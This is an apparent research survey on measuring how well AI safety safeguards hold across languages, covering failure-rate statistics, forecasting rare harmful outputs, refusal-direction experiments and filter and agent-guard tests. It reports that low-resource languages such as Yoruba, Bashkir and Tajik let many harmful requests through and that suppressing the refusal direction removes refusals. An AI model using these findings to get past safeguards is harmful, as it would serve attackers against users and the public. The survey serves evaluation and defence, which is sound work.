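*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar approach for NIST in the United States and applies it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's announcement, the statistical models often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but required more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A safeguard that always fails on the same 5% of requests needs a different repair from one that fails on any request 5% of the time, although both have the same average failure rate.

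Evaluators outside the companies have newer guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government measurement bodies. It builds on an earlier NIST document and covers the objectives of an evaluation first, then the choice of tests.

A hierarchical model can also make predictions about untested languages. In the beta illustration, it predicts an average rate of 5% for a new language and a rate above about 11% for one new language in 20. These predictions assume that the untested languages come from the same population as the tested ones. Drawing the tested languages at random justifies that assumption. If they were instead hand-picked from well-resourced languages, the model would still apply their results to Hmong and Guarani, and its margins of error wouldn't account for the difference between the two groups.

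Even if the languages were drawn at random, the prediction depends on the shape of the curve used to describe their rates. If most languages have a rate near zero and a few have 50%, a single bell curve describes neither group well. Adding each language's resource level or script to the model can help. But if the tests stopped at medium-resource languages, the prediction for lower-resource ones relies on the same relationship continuing below that level. The number of languages matters more than the number of requests, because the prediction depends on how much rates vary between languages, and five languages give only five rates from which to estimate that.

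*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights such estimates by how often people use the system for each kind of task. Weighting by language instead would give the average over users, with a margin of error. Evaluators rarely know the usage shares exactly, so one of the paper's experiments adds errors of up to 20% to them.

### Estimating failures nobody has found

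The calculations so far treat all failures alike. A tester may also want to know whether some kinds of failure have not turned up yet, such as a filter that misreads one script. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, which tests software automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs.

The basic formula comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and dates from their wartime work on the Enigma cipher:

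chance that the next input reveals a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ inputs tested

The reason is that if we set aside one tested input at random, its type is missing from the rest only if that type appeared exactly once. The share of inputs whose type appeared exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that one more input would reveal a new type. For example, if 10,000 requests revealed 40 types of failure, 12 of them only once, the chance that the next request reveals a new type is about 0.12%.

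The formula needs no assumption about how many types exist, but its guarantees are weak for rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution. With 10,000 inputs, the true chance is within about 5 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, but that guaranteed range is too wide to be useful for an estimate of 0.12%.

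Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend the same formula for deciding when to release software because it overestimates the risk on average, though it may well be too low in a single test. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true chance only 53% of the time. They also explain that the formula estimates how many users will meet a new defect when the inputs are user reports, but only how likely the fuzzer is to find one when the inputs come from a fuzzer.

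The units sampled can be languages instead of inputs, since Böhme also covers samples in which one unit contains several types. The expected number of new types in the next language is about the number of types found in only one language, divided by the number of languages tested. In another hypothetical example, if 9 types each appeared in only one of 72 randomly drawn languages, one more language would reveal 0.125 new types on average, and eight more would reveal about one. An evaluator can weigh that against the cost of eight translators.

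Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs the tester could have generated, so a test written entirely in usual scripts can't be used to estimate failures in transliterated text. The estimates also depend on the chance of finding each type staying about the same during the test. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by concentrating on promising inputs, as human red-teamers do. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer of this sort on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the resulting bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. However, such campaigns involve far more inputs than most tests of safeguards.

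The estimate is hardest to use when there have been no failures, because there are no failure types to count. Böhme avoids this problem by sorting inputs by the path they take through the program and counting the paths seen only once. Language models have no obvious equivalent. The method requires an input to always belong to the same type, but a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

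Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn that inconsistency to use. A request that gets a refusal nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. They call this its elicitation probability, and they forecast how high the highest one will be in a much larger set of requests. They first convert each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

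Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

As a simplified example, suppose the top 1% of requests in a test have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. Extending the line through these two points gives a predicted probability of about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 13% for the worst of 100,000. The evaluator can make this forecast even if none of the tested requests got a harmful answer on its first attempt.

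The method was tested with several Claude models on generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all tests of the worst request, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers but misses other wordings of the same information.

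A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds no failures and provides almost no information about deployment. It is too coarse to show that a rate is below 1% when the forecast is 0.5%. The method would also be harder to apply to languages than to requests. With 72 languages, the ten highest scores would make up about a seventh of the sample, too large a share to be treated as extremes, and several might come from one language family or one badly translated script.

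### An attacker does not sample at random

All these methods assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied larger numbers of requests from the same source and left out attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Kaur argues more generally that a safeguard may fail only on inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use, so a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless we assume some link between the two sets of inputs.

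Suppose a system passes the full test of 94,000 answers, and the claim that fewer than 1% of languages are weak is true. On a list of 7,000 languages, up to 69 could still be weak, and the claim puts no limit on how weak they are. An ordinary user whose language is drawn at random from the list has less than a 1% chance of getting a weak one, but an attacker looks for weak languages and can start with the likeliest candidates.

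Skilled testers can search the way an attacker would, but their messages are not independent trials. If a red-teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, Kaur counts one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different person, or at least with no knowledge carried over from the first trial.

One such trial can still provide a lot of evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because an unsafe system would resist with probability 0.1 and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. But if the red team succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, its failure would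 lower the odds by only a third.

Evaluators need a way to estimate those success rates. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system already known to have the weakness, and finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its testers succeed against one. For languages, an evaluator could remove the protection in a few languages chosen at random from the list, without telling the red team which, and record how often the team finds one of them.

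## Judging whether protection carries over to untested languages

Testing a practical sample of languages can't show that every language is safe, so a developer who wants to claim that all of them are has to argue from how the safeguard works. The usual argument is that a multilingual model converts all languages into the same internal concepts and refuses harmful requests through one shared mechanism. If so, protection that works in German and Thai should also work in Hausa, because the same parts of the model handle all three.

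The argument has four premises:

- The model understands requests in the untested language.
- Harmful and harmless requests in that language differ inside the model in the same way as they do in the tested languages.
- One mechanism produces refusals in every language.
- Harmful requests in the untested language activate that mechanism strongly enough to cause a refusal.

If only the first premise fails, the model's poor comprehension of the language protects against misuse for now. If any other premise fails, the model may understand a harmful request and answer it.

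### Evidence for one refusal mechanism

When a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found a pattern in these numbers, called a direction, that tends to be strong when a model refuses and weak when it complies. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in several open models, using the same 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages.

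Suppressing the pattern found in English made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Suppressing patterns found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. Strengthening the pattern reduced compliance, and in Gemma 2 compliance fell to zero in most languages. Because changing the pattern changed the refusals, these results are evidence that the pattern causes refusal, and they strongly support the premise of a shared mechanism.

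Even if a model uses the same refusal mechanism in every language, harmful requests in some languages may not activate it. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba.

The paper's title limits the finding to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those where the model already refuses reliably. That limit is reasonable in a study of mechanisms, but using the finding to support a coverage claim is circular. A developer would have to test Hausa to learn whether it is safety-aligned, and would then no longer need the finding to support a claim about Hausa. Wang and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

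Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measure this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight and distinct clusters. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so a good score doesn't guarantee protection. Wang and colleagues think Yoruba scored well because its harmful requests form a compact cluster, even though that cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one.

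### Languages that barely trigger refusals

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so its high failure rate might have been specific to Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
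|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

These rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, including useless ones, so they overstate the danger. In Belarusian, about 24% of answers were not refusals, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal pattern, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The mechanism therefore works to some extent in all three languages, but ordinary harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik barely activate it. Refusal patterns taken from Bashkir and Tajik failed to control refusals reliably in any of the four languages, including their own.

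Belarusian may owe its partial protection to its closeness to Russian. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi but is written in Cyrillic, so any protection the model has in Farsi may not carry over. The experiment didn't include Russian or Farsi, so it can't confirm either explanation. It also relied on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, a method that works least well for Bashkir.

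Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, worked with native speakers of all four languages they studied (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili). Their dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that models should decline. The native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote each one as someone in their community might ask it.

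The study measures how strongly harmful requests activate the English refusal pattern:

retained share = shift along the English pattern caused by harmful requests in the other language ÷ shift caused by harmful requests in English

The shift is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same language. A share of 100% would mean that harmful requests in Hausa activate the pattern as strongly as English ones, and a negative share means they move the model in the opposite direction. Across three models and four languages, the share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the questions to suit the local culture changed the share by no more than about three percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main cause of the low shares.

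Poor comprehension explains some of this. The native speakers found repetition, sudden language switches and corrupted Amharic script in the models' answers. But they also found a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, which is the failure that matters most for safety.

The retained shares all come from one layer, and the refusal signal may sit at a different depth in different languages. Ivanova took the pattern from layer 30 of Qwen but found that Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around 20 to 25. A share near zero at layer 16 therefore doesn't prove that the signal is missing from every layer. Oppong and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, because they measured the pattern without changing it. Their results still give serious reason to doubt that refusals in English carry over to these four languages.

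### Safety features that depend on the language

Even in languages with plenty of data, the shared mechanism may not be fully separate from the language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2-9B in eight widely used languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, to find the features most closely linked to harmful answers and those that identify the language of a request.

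In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, where the safety signals were strongest, the two kinds of feature overlapped considerably. In Gemma they stayed largely separate. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this overlap entanglement, and they showed its effect by suppressing the harm-related features while the models answered in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi, while Gemma did not.

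Of the languages compared, English shared the fewest safety features with the others in the late layers. This is compatible with the finding that the English refusal pattern works across languages, because the two findings concern different levels of detail. One broad pattern can control refusals in many languages even if the finer features that feed into it differ between them. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared only the five strongest features of each kind in each layer, so they may have missed some that the languages share.

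Wang and colleagues tested the same three models, which allows a rough check of whether entanglement goes with uneven protection. Outside Yoruba, the highest compliance rate in any language was 8% for Gemma, 23% for Qwen and 29% for Llama. So Gemma, the least entangled model, was also the most evenly protected across those languages. Three models are too few to establish a link, and Gemma still complied with 57% of the requests in Yoruba. The differences show that a developer can't apply evidence about one model's internals to another.

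### Refusals in languages left out of safety training

A more direct test is to train a safeguard in some languages and measure how well it works in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* did this for refusals, training on safety examples built from templates in 44 languages and testing with harmful requests in 60. In the 16 languages used only for testing, the unsafe-response rate fell to nearly the same level as in the 44 training languages.

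Two papers on how transfer works inside a model also tested languages left out of safety training. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) left Bengali out of the safety training of Llama 3.1-8B, and the model still gave significantly fewer harmful answers in Bengali than it had before the training. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified internal pathways that several languages share. Disabling them weakened refusals in lower-resource languages much more than disabling random pathways of the same size, and strengthening them improved safety in languages left out of the training.

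This is the best evidence that trained refusals can transfer. But an average over 16 languages can hide a poor result in one of them, and Bengali can be safer than it was in the original model and still be less safe than English.

### Filters in languages left out of safety training

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to build a filter for 100 languages from safety data in 13. They started from XLM-R, an older language model already trained on text in all 100. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them, then trained the filter on one or two well-resourced languages from each group.

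They report results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 100. The table shows scores for the larger of two CREST models in English and in some of the 11 low-resource languages that Bansal and Mishra left out of the safety training.

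| Language | In safety training | Average F1 on six tests | F1 on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Slovenian | No | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Javanese | No | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Thai | No | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | No | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Icelandic | No | 82.6 | 78.0 |
| Mean of the 11 | No | 84.8 | 81.3 |

Averaged over six tests, the gap between English and the 11 other languages is 1.6 points, which probably understates it. Some of the tests, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The smaller CREST model scored 91.5 on HarmBench in Javanese and 80.9 in English, which may only mean that it flags more text in Javanese, harmful or not. On Aegis 2.0, which mixes safe and unsafe texts, the gap is 3.9 points.

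Even so, some of the filter's safety training clearly carried over to other languages. The filter did about as well in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were also left out of that training, as in German and Spanish, which were included. Training in a related language helped most. A version trained only in Hindi averaged 86.3 in six languages from the Indic group, while one trained only in Chinese averaged 82.7. In Sindhi, training in Hindi worked slightly better than training in Sindhi itself (86.1 against 85.6).

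But XLM-R had already been trained on text in all of these languages, so they were new only to the safety training. The results are no evidence about the thousands of languages outside XLM-R's 100, and the main results give separate scores for only 14 of the 87 languages left out of the safety training set. Most of the tests, like the training data, were also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected texts about local norms, the larger model's score dropped to 56.8. *IndicGuard* (2026) found the same weakness in a filter for Indian languages. On user requests in languages left out of training, the filter's scores ranged from 75 in Konkani to 84 in Nepali, and protection transferred worst to expressions tied to a local culture.

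*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter for users' requests, trained in 46 languages. The developers held back between 10% and 70% of the data in each language for testing, with larger shares for scarcer languages. Because all 46 languages were in the training data, this only tests the filter on new requests in familiar languages and can't show how well it would work in a language it wasn't trained on.

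Problems during development are more informative about transfer. In early tests, the filter missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English, which the developers blamed on English-only training. They then added translations of only the harmful examples, and the filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

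Adding harmless translations reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In Indic languages, the smaller version of the final filter misses 5.8% of harmful requests but blocks 68.5% of harmless ones. It misses 8.7% and blocks 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 0.3% and 22.1% in English. A test containing only harmful requests would not reveal the overblocking, so protection would appear to have carried over successfully.

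*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the blocking of harmless requests to a shortage of harmful examples in the two groups, where they make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data. But the cause is still unclear, because the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European group (26.7%), where the filter blocks far fewer harmless requests. The breakdown by language group has no row for the seven African languages in the training data. For three of them (Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba), the developers also switched off an automatic translation check because it had rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations in a trial.

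### When only the user's request changes language

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading email or making payments. An agent guard is a filter that approves or blocks each step the agent proposes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran 19 guards on 1,220 labeled steps. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else unchanged, so the correct decision stayed the same.

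To allow for random variation, the researchers subtracted the share of decisions that changed after a trivial edit to the spacing. After this adjustment, translating requests into French changed an average of 1.5% of decisions across the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Translating them into Amharic changed 4.4%. Rewording the requests in English had less effect. The four guards built specifically for agents were the most sensitive, and one of them changed 12% of its decisions in Swahili before the adjustment.

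Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, by up to 5 percentage points. All the significant increases in missed attacks occurred in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of unsafe steps when the requests were in the original English and 7.4 percentage points fewer when they were in Amharic.

The averages don't show how concentrated the changes were. In a task about finding a Paris hotel, one guard blocked 12% of the steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The 1,220 steps come from only 58 requests, so the margins of error are probably too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge.

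The frontier guards, meaning those that use the most capable models, barely changed their decisions across languages, but this is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems. Only one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, received the Swahili and Amharic requests, and it made exactly the same decisions on the original English tasks with and without the request. It could apparently judge every step from the rest of the record, which was still in English, so its stability doesn't show that it understands Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 were stable in German, French and Turkish, but nobody tested them in Swahili or Amharic, where smaller guards had the most trouble.

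### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages, and both results can be true of the same model. The refusal pattern worked across 13 languages in which models already refuse fairly well, but harmful requests activate it weakly in Yoruba, Bashkir, Tajik and the languages in LoDNA.

The range of languages in the safety training probably matters as well. CREST was trained on 13 varied languages and *How I Aligned Your Model* used 44, and both report good results in languages left out of training. The models that Oppong and colleagues studied had mostly learned to refuse in English, and HaloGuard's early failures also followed English-only training. In a small direct comparison from CREST, training in Hindi and Chinese together gave better results than training in either alone, in both language groups tested. But nobody has trained the same chat model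 once in English and once in many languages and then compared its refusals in Hausa, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Filters and trained refusals also fail differently. A filter that has low confidence in a language may block too much, while a model that doesn't recognize a request as harmful may answer it. Using both helps less if they are weak in the same languages. Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful requests in one language and the model behind it, tested alone, answers 30%. If the failures are independent, 6% of requests get through both, but if the model answers every request the filter misses, 20% do. A developer therefore can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying two rates measured separately.

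The effect of model size is harder to judge. Nearly all the studies of internal mechanisms used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the leading commercial ones. Larger models probably represent rare languages better, and Lee and colleagues found almost no gap between languages in some frontier models, though only for MultiJail's fairly well-known languages. Among open agent guards, one with 27 billion parameters barely changed its decisions, while one with 30 billion was among those that most often blocked harmless steps.

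### What a developer has to show

Evidence of a shared mechanism makes transfer plausible, but it can't replace results from held-out languages. The developer has to test the system the claim covers, with its filters on, because the balance between safety and language features differs even between models of similar size. The developer also needs to include harmless requests and report results for each language separately, or a filter like HaloGuard will look better than it is.

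A language counts as held out only if the safety training included no text in that language, not even translations of the test requests. Leaving out one language at a time may be too easy a test. If the developer holds out Marathi but trains in Hindi, a good result shows only that protection reaches a close relative with the same script. To support a claim about language families with no safety data, the developer should hold out whole families, such as Turkic.

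The held-out set should also include the languages where the developer expects the worst results, chosen before anyone sees the scores. Based on the studies so far, these would include languages like Tajik and Bashkir for Qwen2.5-14B. If protection holds there, that would be much stronger evidence that it carries over to untested languages than another good result in Italian.

A few held-out languages cannot support a broad claim on their own. Suppose 16 languages drawn at random from the untested ones all pass, with tests thorough enough to expose any weak language. At 95% confidence, up to 17% of the untested languages could still be weak (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 randomly drawn languages, all passing. The hand-picked languages expected to be worst don't count towards these totals.

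Internal measurements could reduce testing if they reliably predicted which languages fail. In Ivanova's study, separation scores ranked five languages in nearly the same order as their refusal rates, but in Llama the same kind of score rated Yoruba above German. A developer relying on such a measurement should set a passing score in advance and check it on held-out languages. Until the measurement passes that check, developers can use poor scores to decide which languages to test first, but they should still test the languages that score well.

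## Using predictions to decide which languages to test next

The illustrative plan for 120 languages left 270 untested. If evaluators find the money for another 20, they could draw them at random or use their existing results to choose languages where failures seem likely. Guided testing should find more failures for the same money, but it distorts the average unless the evaluators correct for it.

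The procedure is a loop:

1. Test a first batch of languages, chosen at random or for variety.
2. Fit a predictor, a statistical model that estimates the unsafe-response rate from facts known about every language on the list, such as its script, its family and how much web text it has.
3. Use the predictor to rank the untested languages.
4. Test the languages at the top of the ranking.
5. Add the new results, refit the predictor and repeat until the budget runs out.

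*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop of this kind for any model whose test answers are expensive to label.

Evaluators can rank languages by expected failure rate or by uncertainty, and the two rankings can differ. Suppose the failure threshold is 10%, and the predictor gives one language a rate of 8% (95% range 5.6% to 11%) and another a rate of 4% (95% range 0.6% to 23%). The first language has the higher expected rate, but the second is more likely to be above the threshold (about 16% against 11%, if the errors follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale). Evaluators looking for weak languages should therefore rank by the chance of exceeding the threshold, which accounts for both the expected rate and the uncertainty. Testing the most uncertain languages improves the predictor most, so it makes sense in the early rounds.

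*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives an idea of how much ranking can help, though it ranked prompts instead of languages. It took prompts that had not failed in five attempts and ranked them by how likely they were to fail in further attempts. Testing the top 10% found 25.4% of the hidden failures in a Qwen model and 18.7% in a Gemma model, compared with about 10% for a random sample of the same size. Ranking roughly doubled the yield, but most of the hidden failures in both models were outside the top 10%.

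### How predictable a new language is

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) tested open models on matched school maths problems in 15 languages. They left out each language in turn and predicted its results from the other 14. Their predictor used the language's page count in Common Crawl, its grammatical distance from English, how efficiently each model splits text in that language into tokens, the model's size, and whether it reasons before answering.

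The predictions of a language's average difficulty were off by about 3.2 percentage points, and those of a particular model's score by about 6.0. Adding results from ten problem templates in the new language cut the errors to 2.4 and 4.2 points. The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation due to particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages. For example, Apertus-70B's predicted score in English was 75%, but it scored 23%.

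A safeguard test usually covers one system, so those model-specific surprises matter more than the average difficulty of a language. A small trial in each candidate language would help, but less than it did in maths, because harmful answers are rarer than wrong ones. If a model responds unsafely to 5% of requests in a language, a trial of ten requests would find no failures 60% of the time.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared general skill and safety for 10 leading models in 10 languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a general knowledge test were associated with lower attack success, with a correlation of −0.47. Once the researchers removed the average of each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. So knowing that a model is unusually weak in Spanish for a model of its standard barely helps evaluators predict whether its safeguards are unusually weak in Spanish.

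A predictor trained on safety results would probably work better, and language technology already has a well-tested design for one. *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces LangRank, which ranks languages by how useful their training data would be for a task in another language. It combines many small decision trees, using features such as shared vocabulary, amount of data, and geographic, genetic and grammatical distance. The researchers tested LangRank each time on a language left out of its training, and scored its top three choices on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking.

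LangRank scored 51.1 for machine translation, compared with 29.2 for the best single feature. For analysing sentence structure, it scored 65.0, compared with 52.3. Without the features that require a dataset, its translation score fell to 32.6. This drop matters for safety testing because many untested languages have little usable data. An evaluator could train the same kind of ranker to rank languages by unsafe-response rate, but would first need results from a fair number of languages.

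*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) compares the successors of LangRank on ten tasks. It recommends a trained ranker where results for the task exist, and otherwise a simple average of several language distances. On a topic classification task with 762 target languages, a trained ranker's first choice of source language came within 10% of the best choice for the model XLM-R. The averaged distance came within 30%, and single distances did worse, at 39% to 63%. But on another topic classification task, always choosing English beat every ranker for the same model, so evaluators should check a ranker against a simple rule before relying on it.

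### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high failure rate in Swahili may come from a weak model, hard requests, the language itself or a few bad translations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the pupils, and a safe answer counts as correct:

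probability of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | Models |
| δ | How much more robust the model is in this language than in English | Models and languages |
| β | How hard the request is to refuse, measured in English | Requests |
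| γ | How much harder the language makes every request, for all models | Languages |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | Requests and languages |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Requests |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a request has β = −1 and α = 1. In English the bracket is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the model answers safely 95% of the time. In another language with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.4, the bracket is 2.3 and the probability of a safe answer is 91%. If this request also has a problem specific to that language, so that τ = 1.5, the bracket falls to 0.8 and the probability to 69%.

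The next step depends on the cause. A high γ suggests that most developers need more safety data in the language, while a strongly negative δ is a problem for one developer. A high τ is a reason to check the translation first.

The data can't fully separate γ from τ. If every Swahili request is harder by the same amount, the cause could be the language itself or a separate gap for each request. The researchers therefore used the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages as anchors and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are near zero unless the data clearly show otherwise.

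In simulations, this way of choosing anchors worked well when the gaps made some requests harder and others easier. When half the requests had gaps and every gap made its request harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random. Translations with the same fault throughout could make all the gaps go in one direction like this.

The study sent MultiJail's 315 requests in 10 languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, which gave 1.9 million responses. The configurations are 16 models from five families, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each run at up to four randomness settings. The setting made little difference to a model's robustness, so the study is closer to a test of 16 systems than of 61.

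Models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others too, which is why a single θ for each model works. The evidence for this was strong in MultiJail but only just met the researchers' criterion in XSafety, the second test set.

### Finding mistranslations

Large values of τ were useful for proofreading the translations. Native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of every request, 945 human translations in all. They found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable faults, together 11% of the total.

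Six of the poor translations were also among the requests with the most extreme values of τ, where about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and "drugs" had become "medicine". A model that helps with these milder requests may wrongly appear unsafe.

The car request accounts for seven of the study's 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Native speakers checked only two of those seven versions, and mistranslation may not explain all seven gaps. Across all requests, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

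Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Of 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme gaps, native speakers judged that 12 either involved something foreign to them, such as a US Social Security number, or sounded less threatening in their language. Checking the requests with the highest τ takes little effort and helps find bad items, but a request can have a large gap even when its translation is faithful.

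### What the model can predict

The researchers measured the quality of predictions with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the researchers held out | Item response model | Best simpler predictor |
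|---|---|---|
| Random individual results | 0.939 | 0.894 (lookup by request and language) |
| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.701 (each model's average) |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863 (lookup by request and language) |

For each request in each language, the lookup predicts the average result of the models already tested. It predicted better than the item response model on unseen model families because it doesn't need an estimate of a new family's robustness, which the item response model has no data to make. An evaluator testing the first model from a new developer may therefore get better predictions from a plain table of past results. In a new language, the lookup has no entries and scores 0.5.

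An AUC of 0.875 for a held-out language measures how well the predictive model ranks answers within that language, that is, which requests and which tested models are likely to fail there. It doesn't show which language to test next. Without results from a language, the predictive model can't estimate γ, so it can't rank Hausa against Tamil by risk. It can't estimate τ for a new language either, and the AUC was 0.875 with or without that term.

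The item response model can help evaluators decide which requests to send first in a new language. To decide which language to test, they would have to predict γ and δ from features such as resource level, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did for maths. The study has only 10 languages, very few for fitting such a relationship.

### When English is the least safe language

For 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of all 10 languages. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. If each model is counted once, at its standard setting, English had the highest rate for 6 of 16 models. Averaged over all the Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok configurations that don't reason before answering, it was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

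Failures to understand explain little of this difference. The researchers checked Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages and found such failures in 2.2% of them. With those answers removed, the rates were 22.3% for English, 16.1% for Javanese, 15.0% for Swahili and 12.5% for Bengali.

English was also the weakest language for some configurations on XSafety (22 of 53), but not quite the same ones, with eight more GPT configurations than before and eight fewer Grok configurations. Whether English is a model's weakest language therefore depends partly on the test requests.

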